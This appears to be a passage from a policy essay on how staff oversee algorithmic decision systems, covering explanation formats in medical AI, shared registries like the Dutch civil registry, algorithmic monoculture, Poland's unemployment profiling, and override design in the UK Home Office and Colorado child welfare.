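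Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than the group shown only the diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than the group shown the list. Neither of those groups was clearly more accurate than radiologists without AI.

Step-by-step reasoning does not seem to have helped radiologists reject more of the AI's errors, although Spitzer and colleagues think it helped them judge whether the AI was right. In their study, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases when they saw the reasoning, and in 25% to 31% when they saw only the diagnosis. With the reasoning, they accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more often, and they had one more correct diagnosis from GPT-4 to accept.

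To separate the effect of the format from that of the advice's quality, Spitzer and colleagues also looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. It was still ahead in another analysis that used all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was correct. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the format, but the experiment gives little reason to expect step-by-step reasoning to make reviewers better at catching errors.

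The list of alternatives had a more worrying effect, because radiologists followed its first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. This is surprising, because doctors use such lists to keep an open mind. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so people stop thinking of others. However, GPT-4 made more mistakes in this format, and those mistakes may have been harder to spot.

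### The same reasons for laypeople and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared explanations for people with very different levels of knowledge. In one experiment, 623 laypeople each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image classifier classified ten of the photographs correctly and two incorrectly.

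Everyone saw the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, or similar images with the same diagnosis. Others read reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. GPT-4V had not made the prediction and wrote its reasons afterwards, so they could not be an account of how the classifier had reached it.

The table gives the change in laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their own judgement without AI.

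| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language model's reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanation formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations made people agree with the AI more often without helping them tell good advice from bad.

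On average, the language model's reasons still improved accuracy, because the AI was usually right. Over 1,000 photographs, these figures amount to about 40 more correct answers than with the prediction alone where the AI was right, and about 11 fewer where it was wrong. The reasons are worth showing if all mistakes are equally serious, but not if the 11 added errors include missed cancers and the 40 avoided errors mostly involve harmless moles.

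The classifier had called a harmless mole a melanoma, and one of the misleading explanations was that the mole's two halves had different shapes. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and this mole was somewhat irregular, but a layperson cannot judge how much irregularity matters. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople even found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

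In a harder task, 153 primary care physicians had to name skin diseases from photographs. Unaided, they put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. They gained most from the prediction alone (about 26 points) and least from the language model's reasons (about 18), though the difference could be due to chance. The one advantage of the reasons was that the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI.

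Wrong predictions hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise protects people, but the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence, because the students were more likely to be right only when the AI was right. The protection was limited, as more physicians showed the same pattern as the students when they saw the language model's reasons before making their own diagnosis.

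In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, Xu argues that experts can test an explanation against what they know, while for others it may become part of the evidence. For example, "The border is irregular" directs a dermatologist to a feature of the photograph that they know how to assess. A layperson can look at the same border and see only that the sentence seems true.

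In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study, 76 dermatologists received AI explanations in their own professional terms. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. But while 34 of them did better with the explanations, 20 did worse, so even specialists do not always benefit.

### A chat or a dashboard

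A language model can also replace the dashboard staff use to look up facts. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 managers from industry three tasks using data from a simulated factory. Some asked a chatbot based on GPT-4o, while others explored the same data on a dashboard with charts and filters.

Overall accuracy was 76% with the chatbot and 73% with the dashboard, a difference that could be due to chance. On the easiest task, finding the day with the lowest consumption, chatbot users scored 93% and dashboard users 86%, though this difference was not reliable in every analysis. Chatbot users also finished faster, in 81 seconds instead of 118. On the hardest task, chatbot users scored 47% and dashboard users 50%, and chatbot users were no longer faster. Chatbot users found the work less demanding overall, but this advantage also shrank as the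 tasks became harder.

A likely reason is that a hard task requires people to compare several figures. A dashboard shows them all at once, while chatbot users have to scroll back or remember earlier answers. However, the tasks always came in the same order, so dashboard users may also have caught up by becoming familiar with the screen.

Managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's, but they were more willing to rely on the chatbot after checking its answer with another tool. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the chatbot and dashboard, so that people can ask a question in words and see the evidence beside the answer. The experiment did not include deliberately wrong answers, so it cannot show whether the combination would help people catch a chatbot's mistakes.

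### Choosing an explanation

A designer should start with the errors the reviewer has to catch. The tax office could take the last 50 flags that proved wrong and sort them by cause. For each cause, it should ask what an inspector would have needed to see to notice the mistake. Evidence helps only if it looks different when the advice is wrong, and most reasons given in support of the advice do not.

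| Error to catch | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The software confused two people | Date of birth and address from both records |
| The register entry is out of date | Date of the entry and a link to the current register |
| A language model misstated a letter | The original passage next to the summary |
| The software overlooked a document | A list of all documents in the file, with the unused ones marked |
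| The taxpayer has an innocent explanation | The taxpayer's own statements about the flat |

The last two rows are easy to forget because a system that looks for evidence to support its flag will not show them. A genuine register entry proves that the taxpayer owns a second flat, but not that anyone pays rent for it, and a letter elsewhere in the file may say that the flat is empty.

Quotations and links should come directly from the records. If a language model writes them, it may invent or alter them, and the inspector then has to check the evidence as well as the advice. It is safer for the model to name the document and for ordinary software to fetch the passage.

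The office should then measure how long a check takes. If comparing the records takes almost as long as reading the whole file, few inspectors will do it. It may help to show only the evidence for the most common or most harmful errors and leave the rest one click away.

For some predictions, no such evidence exists. Nothing in a family's file can show that a 14% risk should have been 9%. The screen can instead show how often the outcome occurred among earlier cases with the same score, and which facts the model did not use (in Colorado, for example, the current allegation). Adding plausible reasons would probably make staff more willing to accept the score but no better at noticing when it is wrong.

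## Deciding how far across organisations one system should reach

Much of the evidence an inspector could check comes from another organisation's records. Suppose the land register still lists a taxpayer as the owner of a flat he sold two years ago. An inspector who discovers this can drop the flag but cannot edit the register. The benefits agency may read the same entry next month and draw the same wrong conclusion, because nobody there will know that an inspector has already found the mistake.

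The tax office could avoid the problem by collecting its own property data, but that would be very expensive and the office would make its own mistakes. Whoever decides on a system's scope has to weigh mistakes that stay in one office against mistakes that spread to others.

### Three levels of scope

Peeters takes the three levels of organisational scope from Young, Bullock and Lecy's *Artificial discretion as a tool of governance*. A language model that summarises files for one inspector works at the individual level, and the Dutch student grant system worked at the organisational level. A system at the institutional level reaches across several organisations.

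According to *The agency of algorithms*, the institutional level in this scheme mainly covers organisations that make policy and set goals together. But organisations can also keep their own goals and share only a data source, as Dutch agencies do with the civil registry, or only a model, as employers do when they buy the same program to screen applicants.

Peeters also distinguishes chains of organisations from networks. In a chain, organisations work in a fixed order towards one result, usually under a common legal framework and with agreed definitions. For example, the police pass data to the public prosecutor, and a prosecutor who finds a wrong number plate in a file knows where to return it for correction. A network has no fixed order, no agreed definitions and no routine for reporting mistakes back to their source. One agency may take "not registered at this address" to mean "lives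 abroad", while another takes it to mean "has not reported a move".

### Why nobody sees the whole process

Suppose a city renumbers the houses in a street. A municipal clerk updates the addresses, and the database records a change of address for every resident. A contractor has built a model for the benefits agency that gives people a higher fraud risk score if they change address often. A benefits officer sees high scores for several people in that street, stops their payments and signs each decision.

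Everyone has done their job, but the clerk doesn't know that anyone counts changes of address, the contractor doesn't know about the renumbering, and the officer sees only a score. The officer is entitled to reject it, but the information that would justify doing so is in another building. Even if the officer learns about the renumbering and rejects one resident's score, the other residents' scores stay high.

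Wider scope reduces transparency and discretion even when a person signs every decision. Peeters points out that the organisation that owns the data often cannot see which decisions others make with it, and that the organisations making those decisions cannot see where the data came from or how good it is. The organisations making the decisions usually have no other source.

Work on a single system can be divided in a similar way. In *Dismantling Digital Cages*, Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe (2022) observed ten meetings of a group of Dutch municipalities, provinces and agencies that were drawing up rules for public algorithms, and interviewed four of the project's leaders. Typically, the department that wanted a system commissioned it, IT staff or an outside company built it, and compliance staff checked it against the rules. The commissioning department was supposed to set the goals, but it relied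 on technical staff to explain what was possible, so those staff tended to lead the design. Four interviews are too few to establish how common this is, though it fits Bovens and Zouridis's account of system designers who became policy makers.

In *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) explain that analysts have to fix general rules in advance, while the people who use a tool know the exceptions. Each group may assume that a difficult case is the other's responsibility, so nobody deals with it. Their running example is planning delivery routes. Someone who plans a route by hand rarely finds the shortest one, which leaves drivers some slack to adapt it. Software can remove that slack, and its designers seldom consider where a driver wants to stop for lunch. If a hundred firms use the same program, this omission affects drivers at all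 of them.

### One wrong entry in the Dutch civil registry

The Dutch civil registry holds the name, date of birth, address and citizen number of people who live or have lived in the Netherlands. Municipalities must by law keep it correct. Officials use it to issue passports and to establish who can vote, who is eligible for benefits and who owes municipal taxes, according to *The Personal Records Database* (2023), a brochure from RvIG, the national identity data service. The tax administration, benefit agencies and pension funds also base decisions on it.

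In *The digital cage*, Peeters and Widlak (2018) studied how this arrangement can exclude people from public services. The title refers to Max Weber's "iron cage" of bureaucratic rules. In the digital version, software and data exchange take the place of those rules, and officials treat the system's records as fact.

Widlak, in *The Digital Cage*, a talk on the book of that name by the same two researchers, describes a model citizen called Esther. She is abroad too often for her work and loses almost everything, from her parking permit to her right to vote. The following steps are invented, but they show how one entry could do this:

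1. A letter to Esther comes back to a benefits agency, which reports a doubt about her address to the municipality.
2. A municipal official visits, finds nobody at home and eventually records that she has moved abroad.
3. The registry passes the change on to the organisations that use her data.
4. The parking office cancels her permit because only residents can have one, and the election office removes her from the roll. Staff in both offices apply their own rules correctly.
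5. Esther complains to the parking office. It confirms that it followed the rules, but it cannot change the registry.
6. The municipality corrects the entry. Her permit does not come back until the parking office reopens its decision, and by then she may have missed an election.

An official at the parking office could override the cancellation at step 5, and Esther would be able to park. She still couldn't vote.

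Peeters and Widlak found that organisations using the registry relied completely on its data, although they were legally responsible for their own decisions. They had no incentive to have a person check an entry. A later study by the same researchers confirmed that agencies accepted the data without looking at a citizen's actual situation. Municipalities came under more pressure to act as enforcers because other agencies had a financial interest in up-to-date records free of fraud. There were also signs that technical convenience sometimes took precedence over due process.

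Authorities may not ask citizens for information that the state has already registered, according to a case study summarised by IISD, a sustainable development institute. This "register once" rule saves people from filling in the same form repeatedly, but it also removes a check, because asking again can reveal that the first answer is out of date.

The other rule, as the Government of the Netherlands' *Address fraud* explains, requires public servants who doubt an address to tell the municipality, which can investigate and visit the home. This duty helps only when someone has doubts, and a clerk who knows a citizen only as a registry entry will seldom have a reason to doubt the address.

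An estimated 350,000 to 600,000 people, or 2.0% to 3.3% of the total, were registered at the wrong address, based on fieldwork in late 2021. Korpel, Kok and Hogendoorn (2022) cite this estimate in *Denken over 'maximaal haalbare kwaliteit' van het adresgegeven in de BRP*, a report on how accurate the addresses could become. Many of those wrongly registered may have suffered no harm, and some may have benefited.

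Automated checks find few of these errors. In 2025, 99.9% of people in the registry had a correct link to the national register of addresses and buildings, according to NL Digital Government, a government website. The link can show that an address exists and that two registers agree about it, but not that the person still lives there.

Correcting an entry is harder than recording it. In *Seen from the perspective of citizens, anti-fraud measures and governance* (2014), the Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that errors can spread so far that the organisation where they began cannot always resolve the consequences. Corrections cannot always be applied retroactively either. Nouws and colleagues retell a case from a related register, in which a woman's car was wrongly registered and she ended up with large, mistaken debts to several public bodies. She could not find out who had made the mistake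 or who could correct it.

Five years later, the court's *Citizens and businesses not yet at centre of basic registers* (2019) said it was still nearly impossible for people to reverse the consequences of such errors without help from an authority that understood the whole system. There was no central place to report the errors, but the government has since set up a national reporting centre. West Maas en Waal's *Reporting center for errors in government registrations*, a municipal information page, says the centre directs people to the right agency and helps if they cannot resolve the problem themselves. Such a centre can restore an overview that no single agency has, but only after somebody has noticed the harm and reported it.

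### Separate errors and repeated errors

Adensamer and colleagues call bias in individual people's decisions "retail bias" and bias in one automated procedure applied to a large group "wholesale bias". The same distinction applies to ordinary mistakes.

Suppose 1,000 people are eligible for a small business loan, and each applies to ten offices. Every office wrongly refuses 10% of eligible applicants. In one version, the offices decide independently. In the other, all ten use the same model on the same data and follow its answer.

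| | Ten independent offices | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| People with at least one wrong refusal | about 651 | about 100 |
| People with ten wrong refusals | almost certainly none | about 100 |

If ten offices each wrongly refuse 10% of eligible people and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a given eligible person is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the offices share one model, the chance is one in ten, because anyone refused by one office is refused by all of them. An auditor who checked each office separately would find a 10% error rate in both cases and miss the difference.

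An applicant needs only one loan, and practically everyone gets one when offices decide independently, whereas the shared model leaves about 100 people without a loan. It is less clear which arrangement is better for fraud investigations. If ten agencies each independently flag 10% of honest people, about 65% of honest people will face at least one investigation. Under a shared model, 90% would face none and the other 10% would be investigated by all ten agencies.

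Real offices' errors are never fully independent, because some files confuse everyone. Suppose one applicant in ten has an unusual file, and each office wrongly refuses 55% of unusual files and 5% of ordinary ones. Each office still wrongly refuses 10% of applicants overall, but the chance that all ten offices wrongly refuse the same applicant is now about one in 4,000. That is far higher than the one in ten billion for fully independent offices, but far lower than the one in ten for offices that share a single system.

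If nine offices share the model and the tenth decides for itself, the chance that an eligible person gets nothing falls from 10% to 1%. The tenth office does not have to be more accurate than the others, as long as its mistakes are independent of theirs.

### When many firms use one model

Researchers call the use of one model by many organisations "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can destroy. Hiring and lending are the usual examples, because applicants rejected by one employer or lender count on being able to try another.

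The table shows the extreme case. Employers who buy the same screening software may set different thresholds or configure it to look for different skills. An applicant whom the software slightly underrates might therefore fail at one firm and pass at the next, but one whom it badly underrates, perhaps because it misreads a foreign diploma, would probably fail at all of them.

Buying from different suppliers does not guarantee independence either. Ten lenders using different models will make the same mistake if they all rely on the same wrong entry in a credit file. The Dutch registry has this effect even though the agencies share no model and each applies its own rules to the same address. An organisation that wants an independent judgement therefore has to ask where the data came from as well as who built the software.

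Measuring the problem requires records of the same people at several firms, because each firm sees only its own decisions. If two lenders each refuse 20% of applicants and decide independently, about 4% of applicants should be refused by both. If 15% are refused by both, the lenders' decisions overlap heavily. Some overlap is desirable, because both lenders should refuse someone who cannot repay. Overlap in wrong refusals is harmful, but it is difficult to measure because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

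### Canada's sorting of visa applications

A public authority can create a similar dependence by itself if people have nowhere else to apply. Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort applications from abroad for temporary visas. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's official impact assessment and an outside technical review with about 3,200 posts from five online forums on immigration to Canada.

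The model sorts applications by complexity and can decide that an applicant is eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone. Officers screen the applicants it finds eligible for other grounds of refusal and make the final decision on every application. They do not see the rules behind the sorting or the model's analysis of a case.

Hiding the model's rules and results from officers protects their judgement from anchoring, as does asking inspectors to decide before they see the advice. But it also prevents officers from noticing when a rule is wrong. The protection may also be incomplete, since an officer who has to assess an applicant's eligibility from scratch can guess that the model did not approve it.

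The model is a decision tree, a series of questions that lead to a result. The outside reviewers suggested trying more complex methods, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The model is therefore readable, but the people who handle or submit the applications cannot read it. The department keeps audit trails and has procedures for testing for bias, but according to the impact assessment, such documents are not public.

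On the forums, applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's experience. One post described a traveller who had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for a planned layover of about four hours in Canada. The refusal letter called his finances insufficient. Other members recommended what had worked for them, such as proof of property or a letter from an employer.

The study gives some evidence that publishing an assessment does not by itself help applicants understand a decision, but these posts do not show that the model caused any refusal. Only about 5% of them concerned this type of visa, and people with a problem are more likely to post. The stock phrases in refusal letters come from officers' decisions, and the department has also used a separate tool to summarise files for those decisions.

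It also describes forum members who reported processing times of many months and worried about missing a job or the birth of a child. If the sorting puts an application in a slower queue, no officer signs anything and the applicant has no refusal to contest. The assessment rated the system as having "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, partly because it only sorts and approves applications.

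### Who bears the cost of a repeated error

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) uses official documents, court records and independent evaluations to reconstruct the history of six state and county systems and examine why some came to help people and others to police them. It finds that the decisive factor was who bore the consequences when the system wrongly selected someone.

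In Michigan, the harm fell on claimants. From 2013, a system called MiDAS automatically accused roughly 40,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud. A single administrative decision started this, but Dedyaev counts nine years of outside intervention to reverse it, including changes to the law in 2017, a state supreme court decision in 2022 and a 20 million dollar settlement in 2024.

Los Angeles County used a predictive model to find people at risk of becoming homeless and offer them help. If the model selects someone who would have kept their home anyway, the county spends money unnecessarily but the person loses nothing, so the county can tolerate many such errors. However, Dedyaev's measure covers only people whom a system wrongly selects. It omits people whom the model overlooks, who may become homeless as a result.

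The child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and a programme for young people leaving foster care in Washington state also used predictive risk scores. Dedyaev places these systems at different points between support and control, so the type of algorithm did not determine how a system treated people.

Dedyaev argues that systems drift towards control because its results are easier to count. New York's labour department publicly claimed to have prevented more than 36 billion dollars in fraud, but could not document the figure when state auditors asked. Prevented evictions are harder to count. Washington's legislature, however, moved its programme towards support in less than a decade, with two ordinary laws in 2018 and 2022.

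The study shows an imbalance that matters more as scope increases. Michigan could apply a new procedure to the whole state at once, but undoing it meant finding and compensating people who had already lost money. The study did not compare wide systems with narrow ones, so it cannot show that scope caused the harm. Also, one researcher chose and coded the six cases, and systems that end up in court leave more documents.

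### The responsibility vacuum

When many organisations contribute to a decision, it may be unclear who has to answer for it. Managers chose the system, developers wrote it, other staff maintain the data and a caseworker signs, but nobody has settled who is responsible for the result in a particular case. Adensamer and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum, and argue that employees cannot be responsible for more than they have the power to decide. A benefits officer who can neither examine nor change a model should not have to answer for discrimination it causes.

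In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that where responsibility disappears with the use of AI, the cause is how people have designed the organisation, and that AI does not make this loss inevitable. If they are right, an organisation can find gaps in responsibility before it introduces a system.

Adensamer and colleagues built VERA, a prototype tool for this purpose, in cooperation with the Vienna Chamber of Labour. An organisation first lists every person and group involved, including outside suppliers. It then states who performs each task, who must solve particular problems and bear the consequences, who has the authority to intervene, and which channels exist for communication and complaints. The questions about authority include who can stop the system, who can change how staff use it and who can correct the database.

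VERA compares the answers and flags possible problems: tasks and responsibilities assigned to "nobody", evaluators who would be checking their own work, and people who are responsible for something they have no authority to change. For example, it will flag a mismatch if the tax office makes its inspectors responsible for complaints about data but only the land registry can correct an entry.

The pandemic prevented the planned case studies, so the developers discussed VERA with researchers and with representatives of workers and employers instead. Its value in practice is therefore unproven. They also designed it for a single organisation with a hierarchy, which limits its use for networks of organisations. For example, the tax office might name the land registry as responsible for wrong entries, while the land registry names the tax office as responsible for wrong decisions based on them.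 VERA might not flag a gap in either organisation, because neither answered "nobody". The two organisations would have to complete it together and agree on the answers.

### What a wide system does better

Someone who moves to another town should not lose a benefit because staff there interpret the law differently. A shared system can give people in the same circumstances the same result. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) argues that AI can make services more consistent and give managers a better view of what staff decide, though its argument is mainly conceptual.

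Sharing data can also prevent mistakes. Kennis Openbaar Bestuur's *Burgers tussen wal en schip* (2015), a Dutch study based on expert interviews and a survey of 1,500 citizens, notes that digitisation avoids many errors because people copy fewer details by hand. It also warns that an error in a linked register can have much larger consequences. Having fewer errors with larger consequences may still be an improvement, depending on how quickly somebody corrects them.

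Rare errors are easier to find in a large system. Suppose a fault affects one applicant in 1,000. An office with 2,000 applicants a year will see about two cases, which look like bad luck. Ten such offices with a common complaints record will see about 20, and someone may notice that all 20 people have a hyphen in their surname. If the offices also share the software, one correction protects every later applicant, whereas ten teams with separate programs would each have to find and repair their own faults.

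A shared system also lets organisations share expertise. Few small municipalities can afford a statistician, and Canada's department needed only one outside review for a model that serves applicants from all over the world. The Dutch government made a related argument for central risk profiles in a document from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. It said central data processing lets municipalities use knowledge of common situations to target their address investigations. However, errors in these profiles could misdirect investigations in every municipality.

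These benefits are most likely in simple work. *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, a study of US unemployment insurance, found that automation improved accuracy in simpler programmes but could increase errors in more complex ones. A date of birth means the same thing to every agency, but the meaning of "living together" may differ between tax law and housing law.

### Choosing what to share

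Organisations can make separate choices about sharing data, models and decisions. The tax office and the benefits agency could both use the civil registry without sharing a fraud score. If they exchange a score, both should be able to see what the score predicts and how old it is. A bare label such as "fraud risk" is especially dangerous because the receiving office cannot check it and may treat another office's suspicion as a finding.

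Corrections should reach every organisation that received the original data. This requires a record of which organisations received an entry and when. When the municipality restores Esther's address, the registry could tell those organisations how long the entry was wrong, and each could then reopen the decisions it made in that period. The municipality could also mark an address as disputed while it investigates, so that nobody cancels a permit before the investigation is finished.

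When a decision concerns something people cannot easily do without, such as a basic income or a place to live, at least one route to it should not depend on the shared system. The loan example shows how much even one independent office can help. But a second official who reads the same registry entry on a different screen will usually repeat the mistake. The independent route needs different information, such as a conversation with the applicant, a home visit or documents they bring in.

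Organisations that share a system should agree in advance who can switch it off for all of them, and how each will work while it is off. An agency that has not handled a case by hand for ten years may no longer be able to work without the system, even after everyone knows that it is wrong.

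## Giving staff the authority, time and information to override

Managers decide whether to switch off a shared system, but the member of staff handling a case has to correct any error the system makes in it. That person usually has a formal right to override the system.

Suppose an inspector suspects that a flag for undeclared rent is wrong because the taxpayer has sold the flat. Nobody has ever trained her to judge when a flag is wrong. She can accept it with one click, but to reject it she has to write a justification, and for that she needs the deed of sale, which is in another agency's archive. Her target is 40 files a day, however she decides them. If she rejects the flag and the taxpayer did have hidden income, the log will show her name beside the mistake, whereas if she accepts a bad flag, the mistake will look like the software's.

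She still has the right to override the software, but accepting its output is easier, even if she distrusts it. Something similar happened in Poland's employment offices.

### How Poland sorted its unemployed

In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". The labour ministry began planning it in 2012, when more than two million people were out of work and there was little money for training or subsidised jobs.

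AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland* describes the three profiles the system used before it ended. The first was for people likely to find work quickly. The second covered about two-thirds of the unemployed and gave access to the widest range of help. The third covered around 30%, people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice local offices had little to offer them. People could not appeal against their profile.

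The software used 24 questions and filled in eight of them from data the office already held, such as age, sex and education. A counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and ticked answers on a list that the unemployed person could not see. Each answer scored from 0 to 8 points, with more points for worse prospects. The software added up the points under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return to the labour market", then applied a formula with fixed limits to choose the profile.

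Before parliament had passed the law, ministry officials and staff from eight employment offices worked out the first version of these fixed rules in discussions. The rules did not come from the law or from an analysis of who finds work. After a pilot, a statistician adjusted the formula so that about 20% of people fell into the first profile, 60% into the second and 20% into the third. The ministry later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect hundreds of thousands of people.

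A person's profile therefore depended partly on how many people the ministry wanted in each group. The law required help to be appropriate to individual needs, but the formula had not measured the needs against which a counsellor would check a profile.

### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

Officially, the software only made a recommendation, but counsellors changed just 0.58% of profiles, according to 2015 ministry data that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Later research puts the share below 4%, possibly because it covers a different period.

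Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how to do it. The system was also unpopular. In a government evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local offices said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

Counsellors had to justify a change in writing, but not an acceptance. A green warning on the screen reminded them that the system recorded every change, and the ministry could check these records. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

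Counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. In one short-staffed office, staff processed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, or roughly seven to eight hours of interviews. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. Writing a justification could easily have used up the next person's interview time.

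Counsellors could, however, influence the result before the software calculated it. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if the problem seemed to be hygiene. Counsellors also had to interpret conditional answers, such as a willingness to move abroad if the pay was good enough.

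In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe such workarounds as one reason counsellors seldom corrected the software openly. The figure of 0.58% therefore understates the counsellors' influence. But a workaround is a poor substitute for an override, because it leaves no record that the list of answers needs another option, and the unemployed person cannot see or dispute what the counsellor ticked.

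Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, points out that earlier research on oversight focused on the limits of human thinking. Her study of the Polish system identifies four groups of factors that affect oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The table arranges the facts above under these headings and suggests a remedy for each.

| Group | Example from Poland | Possible remedy |
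|---|---|---|
| Policy | The ministry wanted uniform decisions but also left the final choice to staff | State when staff should depart from the result |
| Organisation | High caseloads and fear of supervisors | Fewer cases per counsellor, and managers who accept reasoned changes |
| Professionalism | Counsellors differed in how they explained questions and interpreted answers | Training and regular discussion of difficult cases |
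| Technology | A warning and a written justification for changes only | The same steps for accepting and changing a result |

An organisation that responds to a low override rate with a training course may therefore leave most of the causes in place.

Outside bodies eventually stopped the system. Poland's audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the system used. The government then decided to abolish it by December 2019.

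### Teams that decide before they see the score

In Poland, the software's result stood unless a counsellor changed it. Child welfare teams in Douglas County, Colorado, had machine-generated risk scores but decided themselves which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of the teams' decision meetings in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

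The county was testing a tool much like the one in Grimon and Mills's trial. Its score, from 1 to 20, was calculated without the current report. The teams read the family's history and the report, discussed them and reached a first decision. Teams with access to the tool then looked up the score and were supposed to consider it. The usable recordings cover 41 meetings and 207 reports, only some of which had a score.

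When the score agreed with their decision, the workers accepted it without question. They found mid-scale scores unhelpful, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed how often children with each score were later removed from home, which might have helped them interpret the number, but the workers discussed only the score.

When the score contradicted their judgement, staff usually argued that the tool gave too much weight to old events or to a single factor such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. One team decided not to investigate a child with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the earlier concerns.

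Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score, both towards taking action. In one, a score of 16 led a worker to ask colleagues to reconsider ambiguous evidence about a child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to alert colleagues already handling an earlier report about the same child. There was no clear statistical link between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), though a sample this small could easily miss a modest one.

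These teams could easily depart from the score because they had already made a decision and only had to keep it. They also had about 12 minutes per report and could talk to colleagues. Eiermann and colleagues saw no sign that the workers resented the tool or felt threatened by it.

But the workers examined the tool's weaknesses only when it disagreed with them, a form of selective adherence. They correctly objected that the tool ignored the current report, but some of their criticism rested on misunderstandings, such as the belief that it counted parents' criminal records. Although they had all received three hours of training, some admitted that they had not read the materials.

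The study covers one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them. It also cannot show whether the workers were right to disregard the scores.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies written rules to recommend the next case for staff to deal with and the action they should consider.

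The Home Office described the tool to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, during a dispute over a freedom of information request. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department said that staff accept or reject every recommendation, that it sets no targets for either, and that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. After accepting a recommendation, staff still have to enter the action in another system before it starts.

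Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained some of the department's internal documents. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. They also have longer to change a rejection to an acceptance than the reverse. In August 2025 the group complained to the regulator about these features, which it calls "design nudges" in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*. The complaint also covers a tool for reviewing the electronic tags of people on immigration bail, which only lets reviewers accept or reject its recommendation.

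The two accounts are compatible. The Home Office may have no target for accepting recommendations, but Privacy International points to heavy caseloads and general casework targets, which would make any extra step harder to fit in. Neither account gives the share of recommendations that officials reject, so the size of the effect is unknown. The ICO ruled on whether the department could withhold parts of its documents and did not assess how well officials review recommendations.

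An explanation can reveal a faulty rule, so offices have good reason to ask for one. But they can collect explanations without making it quicker to accept a recommendation than to reject it. Suppose an official accepts 45 recommendations a day and rejects five, and each explanation takes two minutes. Explaining every rejection takes ten minutes. Explaining a random tenth of all decisions takes the same time on average, but the official no longer saves time by accepting.

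Staff may also know that a record is wrong but have no means of correcting it. In November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over a border watch list, which is a database rather than a tool that makes recommendations. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, a dedicated team had previously corrected errors in real time. Under a new system introduced in October 2024, only the owner of the original data could correct them, and there was no dedicated way to report an error. The Home Office also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made the record almost impossible to identify.

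In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. A temporary reporting system followed a year later. By March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. The low number of early requests was a poor guide to the number of errors.

### How many minutes an override needs

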